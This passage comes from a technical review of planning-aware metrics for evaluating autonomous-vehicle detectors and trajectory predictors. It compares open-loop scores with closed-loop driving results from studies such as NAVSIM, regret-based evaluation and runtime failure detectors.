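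Tran and colleagues report how much each factor changed the correlation between forecast error and driving performance, and the correlations can be derived from those changes. An ideal measure of error would have a correlation of −1 with driving performance.

| Forecast error measured | RVO | DESPOT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On recordings | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| While driving | −0.77 | −0.51 |

Measuring prediction error while the planner drove with the predictor moved the correlation 77.0% of the way to −1 for RVO and 70.3% for DESPOT. With only eight predictors, these numbers are rough, and a correlation of −0.51 could easily arise by chance. The improvement with both planners is still better evidence than Da and colleagues' correlations, because it compares predictors instead of scenes.

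Tran and colleagues, citing Ivanovic and Pavone, also tried something close to planning-aware weighting by counting only the agent that might affect the ego vehicle's plan instead of averaging over all agents. This shifted the correlation between prediction error and driving performance in the right direction by 0.17 for RVO and 0.20 for DESPOT, compared with 0.77 and 1.16 for the dynamics gap. If the starting point was the ordinary error on recordings, DESPOT's correlation would still have been about +0.45, meaning that larger errors went with better driving.

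This is the closest thing to a test of Ivanovic and Pavone's idea, but it's crude. Each agent either counts fully or not at all. Tran and colleagues chose the agent of interest in their dataset from the three nearest, although Ivanovic and Pavone warn that the nearest agents are often irrelevant. Tran and colleagues also call the factor "prediction asymmetry," but it doesn't account for whether an error is toward the ego vehicle's path or away from it. A gradient-based weight might do better.

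They also argue more generally that planning-aware metrics such as PKL do not close the dynamics gap, because these metrics change how much each error counts but still take the errors from recordings. The same is true of the planning-informed metric on nuScenes. Someone could apply the same weights to errors logged while a vehicle drives with the predictor, so the formula itself isn't at fault, but the score would then lose the speed of an open-loop one.

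Results for complete driving systems suggest that an open-loop score without reactive traffic can rank systems in nearly the same order as closed-loop driving. NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, scores a single four-second plan on criteria that include collisions, staying on the road and progress, while the other agents follow their recorded paths. Wang and colleagues found that its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving performance in CARLA across eight systems. The correlation was only 0.45 for the collision component alone and 0.83 for progress alone. NAVSIM scores the ego vehicle's plan, so these results don't validate any metric for forecasts.

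Weighting errors differently also can't account for a predictor's speed. Constant velocity takes a millisecond to run, while LaneGCN, a neural network, takes 24. When Tran and colleagues ran the DESPOT planner in real time, constant velocity scored 0.753 and LaneGCN 0.637. With thirty times as long to plan, the scores were 0.761 and 0.742. The two closed-loop studies' findings differ on whether forecasts need to be consistent from one moment to the next. Bouzidi and colleagues blame Autobot's poor results with the simple planner on forecasts that jump between different maneuvers, whereas Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between consistency and driving performance.

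### Detectors

The criticism of accuracy scores applies less strongly to detectors. Schreier and colleagues put 16 detectors into the same driving system and ran each on 36 routes in CARLA. The table gives the absolute correlation between each detection score and the driving results.

| Detection score | Overall driving score | Number of collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
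| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the plan | 0.784 | 0.770 |

For the last row, Schreier and colleagues compared plans based on true and detected objects, as PKL does, but measured the average distance between the plans. The same planner drove the vehicle, so a mismatch between planners can't explain why this metric did worse than plain average precision. A likelier reason is that distance between plans, like ADE, doesn't reflect how dangerous an error is. Braking for no reason and failing to brake can change a plan by the same number of meters.

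The 16 detectors were eight designs, each saved halfway through training and at the end. Including half-trained models probably widened the range of quality, which makes it easier to rank the detectors correctly with any reasonable score. Choosing between two good detectors is harder. Still, in November 2026 *Beyond the Benchmark* reported that better detection improved driving. PDM-Closed completed more test drives successfully with improved versions of each of three detectors, mainly because it had fewer collisions. A second, learned planner improved with only two of the three. Even when given the true objects, it succeeded in only 56.8% of drives, compared with 89.7% for PDM-Closed.

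One of Schreier and colleagues' results supports weighting errors by importance. When they gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose from 0.903 to 0.955, but its correlation with the overall driving score fell. They suggest that many collisions happen because the detector misses something directly in front of the vehicle, and that the weighting also favors cautious systems that complete less of the route. Planning sensitivity would have to outperform this simpler weighting to justify learning a cost function.

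The comparison would take fairly little work. Schreier and colleagues needed three days to drive each detector through the routes but only about four minutes to compute the offline scores from the logs. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a similar check of a different safety metric against collision rates in closed-loop simulation. The main extra work for the planning-informed version would be learning a cost function suited to CARLA.

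## Later metrics and use in autonomous-vehicle evaluation

Most later methods do not use the gradient. They compute the planning cost, or the plan itself, once from the system's predictions or detections and once from the ground truth, then score the difference. Ivanovic and Pavone worked on one of these methods and later on a benchmark that scores only the planned path, not the detections or predictions.

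### Alarms while driving

In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Farid, Veer and colleagues, including Ivanovic and Pavone, turned planning-aware evaluation into an alarm that runs on the vehicle. The alarm should go off if a car that was expected to stay in its lane turns into the ego vehicle's lane, but not if it turns the other way.

At each planning cycle, the predictor produces M possible futures for each agent, and the planner's cost function assigns each future a cost at every time step. When a time step arrives, the detector computes the actual cost from the agent's observed position and ranks it among the M predicted costs. A rank near the top means that the outcome was worse than nearly all the forecasts. The planner has already computed the predicted costs, so the check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

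This detector catches missed hazards, which the planning-informed weights handle badly. In the head-on scene, the observed cost would exceed the predicted costs and trigger an alarm. The detector does not flag the opposite error, in which a predicted hazard never appears, even if the vehicle braked for it.

The designer first decides what counts as an anomaly, for example a cost in the top 5% of the predicted distribution. If the alarm goes off when the observed cost reaches the (n+1)th highest of the M samples, then

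false-alarm rate ≤ P(X ≤ n) and miss rate ≤ P(X > n),

where X, the number of samples that land in the top 5%, follows a binomial distribution. This makes it possible to set the alarm without any driving data. With 100 samples, an alarm at the second-highest cost keeps false alarms below 3.8%, and an alarm at the tenth-highest keeps misses below 2.9%. But the two bounds always add up to 100%, so a setting that guarantees few misses guarantees almost nothing about false alarms.

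Farid and colleagues tested the detector on 2,568 forecasts from 260 nuPlan scenarios. They labeled the harmful errors by eye, from plots of true and predicted paths, without using the planning costs. At its best setting, the detector raised false alarms in 8.4% of harmless cases and missed 7.9% of harmful ones. A detector based only on how improbable the agent's behavior was under the forecast had rates of 45.9% and 24.5%. These results are good evidence that planning cost separates harmful errors from harmless ones better than accuracy does. However, only 3.5% of the cases were harmful, so about seven in ten alarms would be false.

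The guarantee was less reliable, as the detector missed 13.9% of the harmful errors when the alarm was set to keep misses below 5%. The bound accounts only for random variation in sampling, and the people labeling the data often judged cases dangerous when their cost was not in the top 5%. The best setting corresponded to roughly the top 35%.

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023), also co-authored by Pavone, takes a similar approach to perception. When a fault monitor detects a problem, such as an obstacle that the radar reports but the camera doesn't, the method builds an alternative scene containing the obstacle. It then estimates the probability that the current plan is risky in that scene, given that it looked safe in the perceived one. In 100 simulated scenarios with deliberate faults, it warned of 22 of the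 24 collisions, on average 4.7 seconds ahead, with five false alarms. A baseline that compared collision probabilities caught as many but raised 57 false alarms. The test was easier than real driving in one respect, because the alternative scene was the true scene with a little noise added, whereas a real vehicle would have to infer what its sensors had missed.

### Comparing the available actions

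For their metric, Li and Yang take the best action in the true scene and compute its advantage over each alternative, first with the true objects and then with the detected ones. The score is the largest loss of advantage, so zero means that the detection error did not reduce the best action's advantage over any alternative.

In one example, the detector mistakenly locates a roadside cone in the vehicle's path. Hitting a cone has a utility of −10, and braking hard has a utility of −5.

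| Cone position | Keep going | Brake hard | Advantage of keeping going |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Detected | −10 | −5 | −5 |

The advantage falls by 10, so the score is −10. In another example, the cone is probably in the way and braking is already the best choice. The detector reports that the cone is certainly in the way, which only strengthens the case for braking, so the score is zero. A change that adds the same cost to every action also cancels out, which solves the problem of the pedestrian passing in front of a waiting vehicle.

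But when there are two actions and the error reverses the choice between them, the formula gives a false alarm and a missed hazard the same score. If the cone is in the path and the detector places it at the side, the score is again −10. The two scores stay equal however bad the collision is. If hitting the cone had a utility of −100, a needless stop and a crash would both score −100, although the stop lowers the vehicle's utility by 5 and the crash leaves it 95 lower than braking would have.

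To test their metric against human judgment, Li and Yang collected 258 pairs of scenarios with real perception errors, where their metric and another one differed on which scenario was worse. Ten drivers favored their metric's ranking over PKL's by 61% to 39%, over the nuScenes Detection Score's by 82% to 18%, and over that of a version of average precision that gives nearby objects more weight by 66% to 34%. Li and Yang argued against the planning-informed metric but didn't include it in these tests, so the survey doesn't show which of the two is better. Like PKL's survey, it measured opinions on selected pairs that the metrics ranked differently.

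Some of the disagreement with PKL comes from errors that barely change the path. In one scene, the vehicle was already braking gently when a phantom car appeared ahead. The path hardly changed, but the braking became violent. Li and Yang's metric rates this error as serious and PKL doesn't, and here their metric seems right. In another scene, phantom cars appeared on both sides and the vehicle drove straight on exactly as before, but Li and Yang's metric again gave a bad score. The score is a useful warning that the decision was under strain, but a poor measure of harm on that drive.

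They also ranked three detectors using PKL, the nuScenes Detection Score and their own metric, and every metric gave the same order. The choice of metric mattered more for deciding when to stop training. The detection score generally kept rising over 15 passes through the data, while neither planning-based score improved much after the seventh. The later passes apparently fixed errors that made little difference to the planner.

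### Regret

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, measure regret, which is how much better the vehicle could have done in hindsight. After a drive, they calculate the reward of the ego vehicle's best response to what the other agents actually did, then subtract the reward of the action it took. In the cone example, the needless stop has a regret of 5 and the crash a regret of 95. Regret therefore distinguishes the two errors, which Li and Yang's score does not. However, the calculation assumes that the other agents would have done the same whatever the ego vehicle did.

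Rewards can be hard to compare between situations. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' scenes, the vehicle predicts that a stopped truck will pull away, changes lanes and crashes. In another, it swerves aggressively to avoid traffic at an intersection. The regrets are almost equal, at 11.4 and 11.7. The researchers therefore convert rewards into probabilities, with each action's probability proportional to exp(reward), and compute regret from the difference in probability. The crash then has a regret of 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. Using probabilities also lets the metric work with planners that have no explicit cost function, which the planning-informed metric can't do.

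Because a difference in probability can't exceed 1, the conversion can give nearly the same score to errors of very different severity. With only the two actions in the cone example, the needless stop would score 0.987 and the crash 1.000. In practice the conversion changed little, as 19 of the 20 worst scenes were the same under both versions of regret.

Those scenes came from 96 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. The 20 scenes with the highest ADE overlapped only 35% with the regret lists. Two random lists of 20 would overlap by about 21%, so forecast error only weakly indicated where the vehicle drove badly. In one scene wrongly picked out by ADE, most of the error came from a distant vehicle that the predictor kept expecting to change lanes.

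Farid and colleagues' method flagged all 96 scenes. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the simulated drivers behaved too differently from the real ones in the predictor's training data, which made the predicted costs unreliable. Scene length may also have contributed, because at a false-alarm rate of 8.4%, ten independent checks would produce at least one false alarm 58% of the time.

The researchers then trained the predictor further on different sets of scenes and tested it on 20 others, three high-regret and 17 low-regret.

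| Extra training scenes | ADE, high-regret | Collision cost, high-regret | ADE, low-regret | Collision cost, low-regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.639 | 10.83 | 0.610 | 0.41 |
| 20 with lowest regret | 0.386 | 7.49 | 0.386 | 0.67 |
| 20 at random | 0.366 | 7.21 | 0.382 | 0.50 |
| 20 with highest regret | 0.333 | 3.76 | 0.366 | 0.40 |
| All 76 | 0.326 | 1.18 | 0.340 | 0.49 |

In the high-regret scenes, better forecasts went with fewer or milder collisions. In the low-regret scenes, training on all 76 cut the forecast error by 44% without improving the collision cost. This fits Ivanovic and Pavone's argument that accuracy should matter most where the forecasts affect the plan. It is also some of the best evidence for the general idea, because the vehicle drove with each predictor. But the collision results that matter come from three scenes, and even there, the last two rows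 have nearly equal forecast errors but collision costs that differ by a factor of three.

Regret cannot replace a quick open-loop score because it can be computed only after the predictor has been used for driving. It also penalizes the predictor whenever the planner fails to find its own best action.

### When better detection makes a worse decision

Regret identifies which mistakes hurt, while *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, September 2026) examines whether fixing a mistake helps. Cong and Luong ran the same detector at low and high image resolution and fed both sets of detections to the same controller. The decision value of the higher resolution is how much it reduces the controller's loss, judged against the true scene.

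In the first nuScenes test, with a simple braking controller, the higher resolution changed the loss in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across the datasets and controllers tested, 34% to 62% of the changes made the loss worse. In one frame, the detector found a bus in the sharper image that it had missed at the lower resolution. The bus was outside the vehicle's path, but the system misjudged its position from the camera image and braked hard. An ordinary detection score would probably count finding the bus as an improvement.

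On all 850 nuScenes scenes, using the high resolution everywhere didn't reliably reduce the braking loss. Using it on at most one frame in five, chosen with hindsight, removed 31% of the loss. These results come from single decisions by fairly simple systems with basic camera-based positioning, so they don't contradict the finding in *Beyond the Benchmark* that better detectors improved whole drives. They show that a detector can improve on average while many of its individual improvements do harm, because the planner's performance depended on the earlier mistakes.

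### Scoring the planned path

Instead of weighting upstream errors, an evaluation can leave them out of the score. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) showed in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that comparing the planned path with a human driver's, as open-loop scoring does, is a bad way to do this. PDM-Open, a small network with no information about other agents, had the best open-loop score on nuPlan, 86 out of 100, but scored 50 to 54 in closed-loop driving. PDM-Closed scored 42 open-loop and 92 to 93 closed-loop.

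*NAVSIM* (2024), which Ivanovic and Pavone co-authored with Dauner and others, keeps the recorded sensor data as input but replaces the comparison with a short simulation, in which a vehicle follows the system's four-second plan through the recorded traffic. The score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC is 0 if the vehicle causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC is 0 if the vehicle leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress relative to what PDM-Closed could safely achieve. TTC is 1 if the vehicle never gets too close to a collision, and C measures comfort. A safe, comfortable plan with 80% progress scores 0.92. The same plan scores 0.5 if the vehicle gets too close to hitting another car and 0 if it causes a collision with one.

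This score is also a cost function, but people chose its weights, whereas Ivanovic and Pavone learned theirs from human driving. The choice of weights seems to matter little, since the top three entries in the 2024 competition kept their places when the organizers weighted progress, time to collision and comfort equally. The benchmark also takes the importance of whole scenes into account by removing those in which holding a constant speed and heading works well. Removing them cut that strategy's score from 79% to 22%, while human drivers scored 95%.

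TransFuser, an end-to-end system, learns to detect objects as a side task while it learns to drive. *NAVSIM* reports that removing this task left the system's driving score at 84.0, while removing a second side task, labeling a map of the surroundings, lowered the score to 81.6. The first result is awkward for any detection metric because it shows that a system can plan just as well without explicit detections, at least by this measure.

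*NAVSIM* doesn't test whether a vehicle can recover from its own mistakes. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors again include Ivanovic and Pavone, added a second stage to NAVSIM v2 to test this. Before testing, the method generates camera images from positions the vehicle could reach after four seconds. The driving system plans again from each position, and a result counts more the closer its starting position is to where the system's first plan led. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average of the second-stage results. Other vehicles now react to the ego vehicle, and the system isn't penalized for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene.

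Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop driving in nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. Average displacement error had almost no correlation with it. But many of the planners were variants of a few designs, and all of them received the true positions of other agents. The study therefore shows that the score ranks planning ability well, but not how well the score captures the harm done by detection errors.

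### Citation, use and what is left for module-level scores

NAVSIM's first competition drew 463 entries from 143 teams, and *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (November 2026) uses both versions of NAVSIM. Neither version's score contains a planning-sensitivity term, even though the inventors of the planning-informed metric helped design them.

The planning-informed metric appears in later work mainly as a point of comparison. Farid and colleagues cite it as a similar idea applied after the fact, and Cong and Luong list it among methods that judge a detector's output after it is produced. Nakamura and colleagues also cite it, but they used Farid and colleagues' detector as their planning-aware baseline. These citations show that researchers took up the argument, but not that they used the formula to choose a detector or predictor.

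A score for the planned path can show that a plan would hit a pedestrian, but not whether the detector missed the pedestrian, the predictor expected them to stop, or the planner ignored a correct forecast. Planning-aware scores for each component can help find the cause in a system that runs detection, prediction and planning in sequence. They are harder to interpret in an end-to-end system, because the path may not depend on the objects the system reports. If the system never uses a reported box in planning, the sensitivity of an outside cost function to that box does little to explain why the system drove badly.

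Researchers still measure perception separately in end-to-end driving systems. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) reports how accurately TransFuser maps its surroundings, alongside its results on NAVSIM v2 and in the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM. The perception score is an ordinary overlap measure averaged over seven classes, so it doesn't weight errors by their effect on planning, which is the problem Ivanovic and Pavone set out to fix.
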